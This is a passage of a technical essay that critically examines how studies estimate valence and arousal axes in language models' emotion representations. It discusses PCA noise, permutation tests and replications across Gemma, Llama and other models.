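At twice the threshold, a map could correlate at 0.83 with perfect human ratings while its direction was 63 degrees from the true direction, v. Two groups working with separate lists of emotions would then find directions with a cosine of about 0.21 (0.46²), and might conclude that their models had different valence axes. Steering along either direction would have 46% of the effect of steering by the same amount along v.

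If new emotions were scored along the same direction and their vectors were equally noisy, the scores would again have a correlation of 0.83 with the true scores. The correlation would be much lower for single stories. If all the noise came from the texts and each vector averaged 1,200 stories, a single story would have 1,200 times the noise variance of a vector. Its correlation would drop to about 0.04, so an axis that ranks average vectors well can still be nearly useless for judging one message.

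The gap between scores and direction is easiest to explain with n fixed and p growing, the limit that Jung and Marron study. With s as the list of true scores, scaled to variance one, the inner-product matrix is approximately

$$XX^{\top} \approx \ell\,ss^{\top} + p\sigma^2 I$$

The noise adds the same amount to every diagonal entry. This raises all the variances equally but leaves the weights unchanged, so PCA still returns the correct scores. But the direction is the sum of the rows weighted by those scores, so it includes noise from every row. The squared cosine between this direction and v is therefore about nℓ/(nℓ + pσ²). It approaches one if ℓ grows faster than p and zero if ℓ grows more slowly. When the two grow at the same rate, the angle depends on which conditions are in the sample, according to *Surprising Asymptotic Conical Structure in Critical Sample Eigen-Directions* (2013).

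*Application of Random Matrix Theory in High-Dimensional Statistics* (2024) concludes from results of this kind that ordinary PCA may be a poor choice for high-dimensional data. Whether it is depends on how strong the real directions are. Jung and Marron give an example with 56 patients and 2,530 genes where the first three components clearly separate tumour types. Gemma's PC1 is another strong case. If the rest of the variance were isotropic noise, PC1's 26.7% share would put ℓ at about 300 times the threshold and the cosine at 0.99. Such noise would barely lower PC1's correlation with valence ratings, so it can't explain why that correlation is 0.72 rather than close to 1. PC1 may represent something other than pure pleasantness, or the ratings may be imprecise.

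### Components with similar variances

Even strong directions are hard to pin down when two of them carry similar amounts of variance. Jung and Marron show that PCA can then find the plane containing both directions without finding either one. A circle shows why, since any diameter is as long as any other. For normally distributed data, a standard large-sample formula gives the typical angle, in radians, by which component j tilts towards component k:

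$$\theta_{jk} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_j\lambda_k}{n(\lambda_j-\lambda_k)^2}}$$

Gemma's first three components explain 26.7%, 13.4% and 11.6% of the variance. If its 171 emotions were independent draws from a larger population, sampling error would typically tilt PC1 towards PC2 by 6 degrees and PC2 towards PC3 by 31 degrees. With 27 emotions, the first angle would rise to 16 degrees. The formula gives more than 70 degrees for the second, well outside the range where it is accurate, so PC2 could point almost anywhere in the plane it shares with PC3. These angles are probably too low, because some emotions are near-synonyms and therefore not independent.

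This would explain much of why arousal is unstable in Hollowell's results, both across subsets of 27 emotions and between PC2 and PC3. A model could represent arousal consistently and still show this pattern, because PCA cannot reliably choose between directions of nearly equal variance. The same calculation is a reason not to treat a good match between PC2 and arousal as evidence that arousal is the second most important difference between emotions. If another property carries about as much variance, the choice of words can determine which comes second.

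Valence is much safer, since PC1 explains twice as much variance as PC2. The gap is smaller in some other work. In Xing and colleagues' sets of six emotions, PC1 explains 30–46% of the variance and the first two components together explain 55–75%, so PC2 must come close to PC1 in some sets.

### Parallel analysis

In 1965, the psychologist John Horn proposed parallel analysis, a way to allow for noise that doesn't depend on formulas for large tables. The researcher generates many random tables of the same size as the real one and runs PCA on each. A component counts as real only if it explains more variance than the corresponding component does in most of the random tables, for example 95% of them.

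Horn's random tables contain independent numbers, so they have the same weakness as the isotropic benchmark. For Gemma, they would set the threshold for PC1 at about 0.8%, which almost any uneven noise would exceed. A common variant shuffles each column of the real table separately. This keeps the differences in variance between columns but removes the correlations between them, which account for much of the unevenness in activations.

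Shuffling whole texts avoids having to estimate D, because the shuffled data vary along the same directions as the real answers. Usman, for example, could shuffle the tone labels among the 40 answers to each task, recompute the averages and the seven vectors, run the PCA again, and repeat all of this several thousand times. If PC1 often explained at least 59.5% of the variance in the shuffled data, its dominance on his map would not be evidence that tone has any effect.

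This check matters more because Usman rescaled the vectors to equal length. Otherwise, vectors that contained only noise would be shorter than vectors that reflected real differences. The test should therefore also compare the original lengths with those in the shuffled data. A clear result would show that the tones affect the activations, but not that PC1 represents valence.

For Gemma, shuffling stories would add little, because the noise from individual stories is so small. Comparing lists of different lengths is more useful. Hollowell computed the effective dimension of the 171 emotion vectors and found that it rises from 6.9 in the smallest base model to 8.4 in the largest. By the same calculation as in the table of noise shares, seven conditions drawn from a space with D = 8.4 would typically have a PC1 share of a little over 40%. Shortening the list from 171 emotions to seven would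 therefore raise PC1's share from 27% to more than 40% with no change in the model. For six emotions it would be about 45%, near the top of the range that Xing and colleagues report, so their larger shares don't mean that valence dominates more in their models than in Gemma.

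## Matching components to human ratings

A component's share of variance shows how important it is, but not what it represents. The labels "valence" and "arousal" are based on correlations with human ratings. In the Anthropic study these are 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal, and in Hollowell's replication on Gemma 2 27B they are 0.72 and 0.67. Each figure comes from one of many analyses a researcher could have run, and a researcher who tries several and reports only the best can find a match even in noise.

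### The choices behind one correlation

Hollowell reports enough alternatives to show how much each choice matters for arousal on Gemma.

| Choice | Options | Correlation with rated arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Layer, using PC2 | layers 26, 31 and 38 of 46 | −0.41, 0.67, 0.74 |
| Component, at layer 31 | PC2 alone, or the best mix of PC2 and PC3 | 0.67, 0.75 |
| Affect norms | Russell and Mehrabian, Warriner, NRC-VAD | 0.67, 0.50, 0.64 |
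| Cleaning step | with, without | 0.67, 0.62 |
| Emotions used to find the components | all 171, or only the 45 with ratings | 0.67, match on PC2 lost |

With one sign convention for all layers, PC2 correlates with arousal at +0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26. Choosing the sign separately at each layer would make the axis look much steadier.

The valence correlation on Gemma is less sensitive to the choice of layer, rising from about 0.5 in the early layers to a peak of 0.75. But *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports that in a newer and smaller Gemma model, the valence correlation collapses around layer 18, although the overall arrangement of the emotions barely changes there.

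Combining 46 layers, three leading components, three sets of norms, two cleaning options and two ways of finding the components gives 1,656 possible correlations for arousal alone. Hollowell took the norms, the cleaning step and the approximate layer depth from the Anthropic study instead of searching through these combinations, and he kept layer 31 even though layer 38 gives a better match.

The Anthropic team didn't state whether it found the components from all 171 emotions or only from the 45 with ratings. Hollowell used the 45 during development and later switched to all 171, and whether arousal is PC2 depends on this choice. He switched so that the ratings would test the same components as the rest of the paper, which is sensible. He also states that he didn't tune such choices to the results on Gemma, and he reports the results with the 45.

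### The best of many correlations

The four invented emotions from the first worked example show how badly choosing the best-fitting component can distort a test. Their PC1 scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the pleasantness ratings 8, 7, 2 and 1, and a permutation test gave p = 1/3. Now suppose the researcher may use whichever of the three components fits best. PC1 separates excited and calm from angry and sad, PC2 separates excited and angry from calm and sad, and PC3 separates excited and sad from calm and angry. These are the only three ways to split four emotions into pairs, so however the ratings are shuffled, one component separates the two high ratings from the two low ones and has a correlation of 0.99 with them. All 24 shuffles fit as well as the real data, so p = 1.

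Using more words reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The next table describes the largest correlation, ignoring its sign, that a researcher gets from several attempts at correlating unrelated, normally distributed scores and ratings. The "limit" is the value that the largest correlation exceeds only 5% of the time.

| Independent attempts | Median, 6 words | Limit, 6 words | Median, 45 words | Limit, 45 words |
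|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

The six-word columns apply to Xing and colleagues, who made 21 maps of six emotions from seven collections of texts or images and three models, then compared them with human ratings. PC1 matched rated valence fairly consistently, while PC2 matched rated arousal strongly for some collections and weakly for others. With six words, a random match exceeds 0.8 about 6% of the time, so chance would produce about one such map out of 21 for each axis. The arousal matches are therefore weak evidence, since they are strong only for some collections. The more consistent valence matches are harder to explain by chance.

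Even the valence result is weaker evidence than 21 independent maps would be, because all 21 use the same six emotions. If the valence ratings of those six emotions happened to correlate with some other property of the emotions, the same coincidence would affect every map.

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, measured this kind of inflation in Mistral-7B, an open model. The study compared the distances between demographic groups inside the model with the distances between the same groups' survey answers. It made this comparison at 1,089 places in the model, including 1,024 attention heads, which move information between tokens. When Robbani shuffled the group labels, the best of the 1,024 heads still reached a correlation of 0.34 to 0.46 in one shuffle out of 20, depending on the type of group.

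For groups defined by race and religion, the best real head scored 0.45. When Robbani chose the head on one part of the data and scored it on another, the score fell to between 0.21 and 0.32. For groups defined by age and party, it fell only from 0.74 to about 0.6. Choosing the best component on the same data used to score it inflates the score most where the real relationship is weakest, which in emotion maps is for arousal.

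### Testing the maximum

The remedy is to make the shuffled data go through the same search as the real data. *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, a standard reference in brain imaging, describes the procedure for images with thousands of points. For an emotion map, it would work as follows:

1. List every layer, component and set of norms that the researcher could have reported.
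2. Compute all the correlations and keep the largest one, T, ignoring its sign.
3. Shuffle the ratings among the words, using the same shuffle for every layer and component, and again keep only the largest correlation.
4. Repeat the shuffle B times and compute the p-value.

$$p = \frac{1+\#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{1+B}$$

*Excess Separability* (2026) gives the same formula for a statistic that takes the maximum over a language model's layers, though its final test uses a single quantity fixed in advance. The formula adds one to both the numerator and the denominator because the real data count as one of the possible arrangements.

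Using the same shuffle for all layers matters because neighbouring layers are nearly identical. On Gemma, the similarities among the 171 emotions barely change between layers 27 and 34, so searching all eight layers is hardly different from searching one. The shuffled data preserve this redundancy, so searching the extra layers raises the p-value only slightly. A Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, would count all eight layers as separate tests.

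Any step that uses the ratings has to be repeated for each shuffle. *GLOW* (2026), a method for finding regions in brain images, similarly rebuilds its regions for every shuffled dataset. Choosing regions on the real data and then testing them on the same data would be circular. PCA doesn't use the ratings, so the components can stay fixed.

Hollowell's permutation test, in which none of 5,000 shuffles matched the real correlations, covers only one layer and one component for each axis. The vectors he released would make it easy to repeat the test on the largest correlation across all layers and components. As a rough calculation, if all 1,656 possible correlations were independent and each used 45 words, the 5% limit for the largest would be about 0.58. Both of his correlations exceed that, as do both of the Anthropic team's, and the true limit is lower because many of the options overlap.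 Selection among layers and components therefore can't plausibly explain these results, provided that the 45 words count as 45 independent cases.

### How precise the correlations are

Passing a permutation test doesn't make a correlation precise. The usual approximate interval comes from Fisher's transformation, which turns r into a quantity with a nearly normal distribution and a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.66 and 45 words,

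$$\operatorname{artanh}(0.66) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{42}} = 0.793 \pm 0.302$$

and converting back gives a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.80. Arousal ratings could therefore account for as little as 21% of the variation in PC2 scores or as much as 64%. For the Anthropic team's valence correlation of 0.81, the interval runs from 0.68 to 0.89. With six words, a correlation of 0.8 has an interval from −0.03 to 0.98.

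Hollowell estimated his intervals by bootstrapping. He made 10,000 random draws of 45 words from the original 45, allowing repeats, and recomputed the correlation for each draw. The intervals were 0.54 to 0.85 for valence and 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal. The Anthropic results fall inside both, so there is no good evidence that Claude matches human ratings more closely than Gemma does. Hollowell also suspects that the layout of Claude's map raises its valence correlation, because its most pleasant emotions sit in a detached cluster, and a distant cluster strongly affects the correlation.

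These intervals hold the components fixed, so they measure how precisely we know the match between this particular PC2 and arousal among words like the 45. They don't include the uncertainty about which direction becomes PC2. That uncertainty is large, as indicated by the fact that the match disappears with only 45 emotions.

On Gemma, PC1 correlates with arousal at −0.13 and PC2 with valence at −0.02. Both correlations are clearly weaker than those of PC1 with valence and PC2 with arousal. The components are therefore not even blends of valence and arousal, such as cheerful energy and tense distress, which would make all four correlations similar in size. But the interval around −0.13 reaches −0.41, so the axes could still be tilted by about 20 or 30 degrees.

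### What shuffling words leaves open

The permutation test and both kinds of interval treat each word as an independent case. Near-synonyms such as "afraid" and "scared" break this assumption because they have almost the same vector and ratings. Shuffling separates these pairs, so the shuffled data look more random than they should.

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) contains an example of this, with related models instead of related words. Across 21 language models, one metric correlated at 0.84 with the models' transfer scores. Shuffling the scores freely gave p = 0.0001, but shuffling them only within families of related models gave p = 0.405, so the evidence came from differences between a handful of families.

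The same restriction would be too strict for emotions, because differences between families, such as fear and joy, are part of what valence means. A fairer test would move whole groups of synonyms together. How much this would weaken the results depends on how many independent cases the 45 words amount to:

- If they amount to 20, a correlation of 0.67 has a p-value of about 0.001 and could survive a choice among nearly 40 independent alternatives.
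- If they amount to ten, which is the number of emotion families in Hollowell's clustering, the p-value is about 0.035 and wouldn't survive a choice between two.

The true number is probably well above ten, because the families are broad and their members differ in arousal. But synonyms are a more serious problem for the arousal correlation than the choice of layer is.

Shuffling also can't separate arousal from properties that accompany it. If PC2 tracked how much physical action the stories contain, it would still correlate with arousal ratings more strongly than in any shuffle. Separating the two requires measuring the rival property and removing its contribution. Robbani did this for the wording of the group labels, since groups with similar names might also hold similar opinions. With the wording's contribution removed, the head that performed best overall still matched the survey at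 0.35 to 0.59 for five of the six types of group. An equivalent check for emotions would need ratings of the stories for action, noise or danger.

### Axes fitted to the ratings

Sun and colleagues used the ratings to build their axes. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to rate 27 emotion words for valence and arousal from −1 to +1, using three wordings of the question, and averaged the answers. They then looked for the weighted sum of principal components that best reproduced the ratings:

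$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_\beta \lVert Z\beta - y\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

Here Z holds the scores of the 27 emotions on the top k components, y holds the ratings minus their average, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. This method is called ridge regression. The fitted axes correlate with the ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, but these correlations use the same 27 ratings as the fit.

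To see how much of this comes from the fitting, suppose that the ratings were random. Without the penalty, the fit finds the point closest to y among all weighted sums of the k components. The 27 centred ratings vary in 26 dimensions, and the components span k of them. A random y has on average a fraction k/26 of its squared length in those k dimensions, and this fraction is R², the share of variation that the fit explains:

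$$\text{average } R^2 = \frac{k}{26}$$

This is exact for the average over all shuffles of the ratings. The limits in the last column of the next table also assume that the ratings are roughly normally distributed.

| Components, k | Average R² with random ratings | Corresponding correlation | Exceeded 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 15 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
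| 20 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 26 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The penalty can only lower these correlations, by an amount that depends on λ. The paper doesn't report k or λ. With five components, a correlation of 0.87 would be strong evidence that the emotion vectors contain arousal, but with 20 components and a weak penalty, random ratings would produce a correlation about as high.

The valence result doesn't depend on how many components the team searched. PC1 alone has a correlation of 0.89 with the human ratings, whereas a single component would exceed 0.38 only 5% of the time if the ratings were random. For arousal, the best single component reaches 0.54. If the team searched all 26 components, the 5% limit for the best of them is about 0.57, so 0.54 wouldn't be significant. If it searched only the first ten, the limit is about 0.52 and the result barely passes, and that is before correcting for the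 choice of layer.

The fitted arousal axis correlates with the ratings at 0.87, but a large part of that correlation may reflect how the model represents two unhappy emotions. Llama gave negative arousal ratings to only two of the 27 emotions, sadness (−0.60) and disappointment (−0.47), and these two account for 58% of the variance in the ratings. An axis that gave these two emotions one value and the other 25 another would correlate with the ratings at 0.79, even though it would not distinguish excitement from gratitude.

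The team also refitted the axes to human ratings from NRC-VAD, which raised the arousal correlation to 0.95. The valence directions from the two fits had a cosine similarity above 0.9 at every layer, so the valence axis doesn't depend on using Llama's ratings of the words. The higher arousal correlation has the same weakness as before, because the team again tested the axis on the ratings used to fit it. Hollowell's fit of several components to arousal on Gemma shares this weakness. Its correlation of 0.89 is close to Sun and colleagues' 0.87, but two flexible fits can reach similar correlations with different axes.

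A permutation test could show how often chance alone would produce a correlation as high as 0.87. It would shuffle the 27 ratings many times, repeat the regression at every layer with the same k and λ, and keep the highest correlation from each shuffle.

### The test on 44,728 words

Sun and colleagues did test the axes on data that weren't used to fit them. They gave Llama single words from the NRC-VAD lexicon, projected each activation onto the fitted axes, and compared the results with human ratings of 44,728 words.

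| | On the 27 fitted emotions | On 44,728 words, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Arousal | 0.87 | 0.23 |

The valence axis accounts for half of the variation in the ratings. This is impressive for a direction found from 27 emotions, because the rated words cover the whole language and most of them don't name emotions. The arousal axis accounts for about 5%. Its correlation of 0.23 with the ratings is weak but real, since chance correlations over so many words are only around 0.005.

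The team's explanation is that arousal depends on the situation, which an isolated word can't supply, whereas valence is part of a word's meaning. This explanation has some merit, and the team cites earlier studies that found the same asymmetry. But the human raters also judged words without context, though they may have imagined one. And when the team asked its models directly to rate the arousal of the same words, the answers correlated with the human ratings at 0.44 to 0.55. The models evidently have more information about the arousal of single words than the fitted axis captures.

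The rest of the gap could come from overfitting, or from using the activation for a single word instead of an average over many comments. But that change affects both axes, and the fit dropped much less for valence. The simplest reading is that the method found a general valence axis and an arousal axis that fits the 27 emotions considerably better than it fits English words in general.

### A map that was given the labels

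Information about emotions can also enter an analysis before anyone computes a correlation. In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a Gemma model and a Llama model with sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into thousands of features, only a few of them active at once. They collected 9,215 English words that people associate with 26 emotions, and used CEBRA-Behaviour to compress about 8,000 of the Gemma model's features into a three-dimensional map. All three dimensions correlated significantly with human ratings of valence and arousal, and the team concluded that these two axes underpin the models' emotion space.

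The mapping method took each word's emotion label as input and learned to place words with the same label close together. Words associated with joy are usually more pleasant than words associated with fear, so a map that groups words by emotion will nearly always correlate with the ratings to some degree, wherever it puts the groups.

The number of words makes this hard to notice. The team had ratings for 7,178 of the English words, enough that a correlation of 0.05 gives p < 0.001 even after correcting for multiple tests. But if the method placed the 26 groups at random, the groups' average positions would typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with their average ratings. If the labels accounted for half of the variation in the ratings, the correlation over individual words would still be about 0.14, which would be highly significant but would not be evidence of how the model arranges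 emotions.

One strength of the method is that the labels don't indicate that joy is closer to excitement than to fear. If the map puts joy next to excitement, that must come from the model's features. The team could test this by comparing the map with versions in which each emotion's ratings are reassigned as a group to another emotion, so that the sample size is 26 emotions instead of 7,178 words.

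Wu and colleagues avoided the problem in a separate experiment in the same study. They trained decision-tree models to predict human ratings of 13,915 English words from the features, and tested them on words left out of training. Predictions of both valence and arousal were far better than with shuffled ratings, and valence predictions were more accurate than arousal predictions. Models trained on English words also predicted ratings of Chinese words, though less accurately. So the features contain information about the arousal of single words, which is another reason to doubt that isolation explains Sun and colleagues' 0.23. But because the models could draw on thousands of features, they could predict arousal even if it isn't one of the main directions along which emotions differ.

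## Whether the axes survive new emotions, texts, layers and models

A map can pass every permutation test and still apply only to one model and one set of texts. To learn whether valence and arousal hold more widely, researchers have to change the model, the texts, the layer or the list of emotions and check whether the axes reappear. Several groups did this in 2026. Valence reappeared in nearly every study, though not at every layer. Arousal reappeared in only some studies, and the texts and the word list seem to matter more than the model.

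### The same procedure on another model

Hollowell ran the closest replication of the Anthropic study. He kept every choice the original team had disclosed, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories, and changed only the model that read them. That model, Gemma 2 27B, comes from another developer and has not been trained as an assistant, so any difference between the two maps is hard to attribute to one cause. A match is easier to interpret, because assistant training can't have produced Gemma's map.

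Hollowell lists five outcomes that would have counted as failures, including leading components that blend valence with arousal and a map that changes around the chosen layer. None occurred. He also required each axis, tested separately, to stay stable when the number of emotions or the depth changes. Valence passed, but arousal failed, by what he describes as a narrow margin. Its correlation of 0.67 at layer 31 is still almost the same as Claude's 0.66.

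The averages over groups of layers show the problem with depth.

| Layers of Gemma 2 27B | PC1 with rated valence | PC2 with rated arousal |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 12–21 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 22–26 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 27–34 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 35–40 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 41–45 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The arousal figures for layers 0 to 26 are absolute values. The sign flips more than once before it settles at layer 27. A sign flip alone means little, but arousal also fits PC1 or PC3 better than PC2 in these layers, so PC2 mostly represents something else there.

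The sixth condition is appropriate for testing whether arousal is a model's second axis, but too strict for testing whether a model represents arousal somewhere. On Gemma, PC2 and PC3 explain similar amounts of variance, so PCA can easily mix them.

Hollowell also checked whether the map depends on Claude's stories. He ran the emotion vectors over documents from public text collections and kept the 723 that activated them most strongly, about 830,000 tokens. For each pair of emotions, he computed the correlation between the two vectors' activations across tokens. These correlations closely tracked the cosine similarities between the vectors (r = 0.907).

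The match sounds like strong support from new texts, but algebra guarantees part of it. If h is the activation at a token and Σ is the covariance of activations over all tokens, the activations of two vectors have the correlation

$$\operatorname{corr}(v_1\cdot h,\; v_2\cdot h)=\frac{v_1^{\top}\Sigma\, v_2}{\sqrt{(v_1^{\top}\Sigma\, v_1)(v_2^{\top}\Sigma\, v_2)}}$$

If activations varied equally in all directions, this would equal the cosine between any two vectors v₁ and v₂, even if they had nothing to do with emotion. Activations vary unevenly, so the match isn't automatic, but some of it would appear for arbitrary vectors too. A good control would apply the same random rotation to all 171 vectors, which preserves the cosines between them, and repeat the comparison.

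### Why 27 emotions lose the arousal axis

Sun and colleagues found that no single component in Llama 3.1 8B correlated with arousal above 0.54. Their use of only 27 emotions may explain the apparent conflict with the Anthropic result. When Hollowell drew random subsets of 27 emotions, PC2 was no longer the arousal axis in most of them. The median correlation with arousal was 0.43, and the middle half of the draws ranged from 0.19 to 0.65. A correlation of 0.54 is therefore ordinary for a list of that length, even in a model where the full list gives 0.67.

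How much of the drop is real depends on which ratings Hollowell used. If he scored the subsets against the 1977 norms, only about seven of the 27 words in each would have had a rating (27 × 45/171). A correlation over seven words is so noisy that arousal would often seem to stop correlating with PC2 even if nothing had changed. With the NRC-VAD lexicon, about 25 words would have had a rating. The components seem to rotate in either case, because the match also disappears when he fits them to only the 45 emotions that have 1977 ratings.

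The length of the list is probably only part of the explanation. Roughly one in ten of the 171 words names a calm or tired state, such as "serene", "sleepy" or "sluggish", so a random draw of 27 contains about three. Sun and colleagues took their emotions from GoEmotions, a collection of labelled comments whose categories include excitement and nervousness but not calm. When a list contains few calm emotions, arousal varies less, so it accounts for less of the variance. Their list may therefore be worse for finding arousal than a random list of the same length.

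The two studies differ in other ways too. Sun and colleagues used people's comments instead of stories, the last token instead of an average over tokens, and a model trained to follow instructions. Hollowell shows that a short list is enough to lose the arousal axis, but these differences may also have contributed.

### Two writers and two readers

In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, researchers at ETH Zurich varied the texts and the model separately. Two small open models, Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, each wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, then read both collections. At nearly every layer, the researchers correlated PC1 with the NRC-VAD valence ratings and PC2 with the arousal ratings.

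The next table gives the highest correlation at any layer and the correlation about two-thirds of the way through the model, the depth the Anthropic team used.

| Reader | Writer | Valence, best layer | Valence, two-thirds depth | Arousal, best layer | Arousal, two-thirds depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Apertus 8B | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
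| Gemma 4 E4B | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

(The paper's text gives slightly lower peaks for arousal in two of the four cases, 0.17 and 0.41, than its own layer-by-layer results.)

Valence replicates in all four combinations when measured at its best layer. But a researcher who fixed the layer in advance at two-thirds depth would have found no valence axis in Gemma 4 E4B. That model's valence correlation on the Gemma stories drops from 0.83 at layer 16 to 0.14 at layer 17, and never exceeds 0.21 in later layers. In Apertus, the correlation is close to zero from layer 2 to layer 17 and rises steeply around layer 20. Valence fails Hollowell's sixth condition in both models.

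The valence information is probably still present at layer 17. The researchers used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the overall arrangement of the emotions across layers. CKA is 1 when two arrangements are identical apart from rotation and overall scale, and in Gemma 4 E4B it was at least 0.73 between any two layers. The simplest explanation is that another direction came to have more variance than valence and became PC1, which would have moved valence to PC2 or PC3. This can't be confirmed from the published results, which compare valence only with PC1.

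*Gemotions*, a replication by a marketing firm, suggests that the collapse isn't typical of Gemma 4 models. It used the much larger Gemma 4 31B and 171,000 stories written by Google's Gemini. At all eleven layers tested, PC1 ran from emotions such as "terrified" to emotions such as "cheerful" and explained 32–39% of the variance. PC2 ran from "serene" and "nostalgic" to "stubborn" and "vindictive", and the project calls it disposition because it doesn't closely match arousal. This is weaker evidence than the other replications provide, because both axes were interpreted from the words at their ends and not correlated with human ratings.

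For arousal, the correlation depended far more on which model wrote the stories than on which model processed them. In both models, the best layer's correlation was about 0.2 on the Apertus stories and a little over 0.4 on the Gemma stories. Even the 0.2 may be partly due to picking the best layer. With about 160 rated words, a single correlation reaches 0.21 by chance less than 1% of the time, but the best of 31 independent layers would reach it about 20% of the time. The layers aren't independent, so the true probability is between these two figures.

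The researchers suspect that Gemma writes stories with more variation in intensity and more physical signs of arousal. Chance could also have contributed, because the noise in an average of nine stories per emotion is more than eleven times as large as in an average of 1,200. Each emotion's nine stories also cover at most nine of the 100 topics, whereas every emotion in the Anthropic design covers all 100. Some of the differences between these emotion vectors must therefore come from topic, and because both models read the same stories, those differences would affect both models' vectors. Writing a second set of stories with each model would show whether the gap between writers is larger than the gap between two sets by one writer.

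Hollowell treats his 0.67, which comes from stories Claude wrote, as a third value in the same pattern. On that view, how strongly arousal appears depends on how much of it the writer puts into the stories.

### Six emotions in stories and faces

Xing and colleagues changed the material most, because four of their seven collections consist of images. They used stories by three models, two sets of photographed faces (AffectNet and RAF-DB), synthetic portraits, and synthetic scenes meant to evoke an emotion. The emotions were anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They took activations from Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3, which process both images and text and have about 8 billion parameters each.

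| Across the 21 maps | PC1 with valence | PC2 with arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Median correlation, 1977 norms | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Median correlation, NRC-VAD | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Maps above 0.8 on at least one set of ratings | 14 | 4 |

The cutoff of 0.8 is close to the 5% limit for six words (0.81), so it is roughly where a single map starts to count as evidence. Xing and colleagues say they use it only descriptively. A map counts if either set of ratings passes, which makes the cutoff slightly easier to clear.

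The 21 maps are far from independent. The median CKA between maps was 0.99 when two models processed the same collection and 0.90 when one model processed two different collections. The gap is wider when the maps are compared by the rank order of the distances between emotions, with medians of 0.95 and 0.66. The 21 maps are therefore closer to seven independent maps, one for each collection, and the four strong matches for arousal could come from as few as two collections.

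The material used to build a map can change it greatly. Maps built from the RAF-DB photographs put disgust near happiness and fear near anger, and the median agreement between their distances and those from the other collections is only 0.04, compared with 0.75 among the other collections. Of the 50 test photographs closest to the RAF-DB disgust vector, 32–46% were labelled "happiness" and only 6–16% were labelled "disgust". This happens in all three models, so the cause is more likely to be the photographs or their labels than how any one model represents disgust.

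A component that replicates very well across models may still not represent arousal. On AffectNet's photographs, the PC2 scores of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 correlate at −0.92. Since the signs are arbitrary, the two models have almost the same second component, but its correlations with rated arousal are only 0.23 and 0.03.

Xing and colleagues also tested held-out emotions. They found the rotation that best aligned five text-based vectors with the matching image-based ones, applied it to the sixth text-based vector, and measured its cosine with the sixth image-based one. For AffectNet and the two synthetic collections, the cosines ranged from 0.29 to 0.53, and all 27 comparisons were more than two standard deviations above a permutation baseline. The baseline is essential because each vector starts as a difference from the average of all six emotions. The sixth is therefore roughly minus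 the sum of the other five, and a rotation that fits those five already fits much of the sixth. The test supports a common arrangement of the six emotions across words and images, but it isn't evidence for valence and arousal over any other pair of axes for describing it.

### What Jeong compared

Jeong reports an agreement of 0.74 to 0.92 between models and of 0.02 to 0.03 within one model. These two main results are compatible because they compare different things.

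The high figures compare different models that read the same short passages. Jeong took each model's activations at the last token of each passage, used them to compute 210 pairwise similarities between emotions, and calculated rank correlations between the models' lists. These correlations measure whether the models arrange the emotions alike, but Jeong didn't compare the arrangement with ratings of valence or arousal.

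The later study also used few passages. It appears to reuse the set described in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026), which has three passages per emotion. If the three passages about guilt resemble the three about sadness in subject or wording, guilt will be near sadness in all five model families. Agreement across the ten pairs of instruction-tuned models averages 0.83. Gemma's fixed word vectors agree with layer 31 a little more closely (0.88, on a slightly different measure), so the words of the passages could account for much of the agreement between models.

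The low figures come from comparing maps built from stories that a model wrote itself. Jeong reports them alongside three related comparisons within Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

| What changed between the two maps | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading passages or writing stories | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Eight settings for writing stories | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Numerical precision (16-bit or 8-bit) | 0.22 | 0.53 |
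| Reading at 16-bit or writing at 8-bit | 0.41 | 0.33 |

The two versions compared in the second row differ in eight settings, including the prompts, layer, token position and baseline, so the comparison can't show which setting is responsible. One of the eight is the number of stories, which according to Jeong's summary was ten in one version and one in the other. The ten may have included repeats, because that version used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and so writes the same story whenever it gets the same prompt. With five prompts per emotion, it could produce at most five different stories for each emotion.

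A map based on one story per emotion would probably disagree with almost any other map, even one made the same way. The 0.02 is therefore good evidence that tiny samples of generated text give unreliable maps, but weak evidence that a well-measured map depends on implementation details. Jeong also describes the comparison inconsistently. One passage treats the version with the original settings as identical to the 8-bit version, but the table reports different results for the two.

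The last row suggests that the individual figures are unstable too. In Mistral, changing both the method and the precision gave higher agreement (0.41) than changing either alone (0.09 and 0.22). Even the effect of precision may come from changes in the texts, because a small numerical difference can change one word of a story and everything after it.

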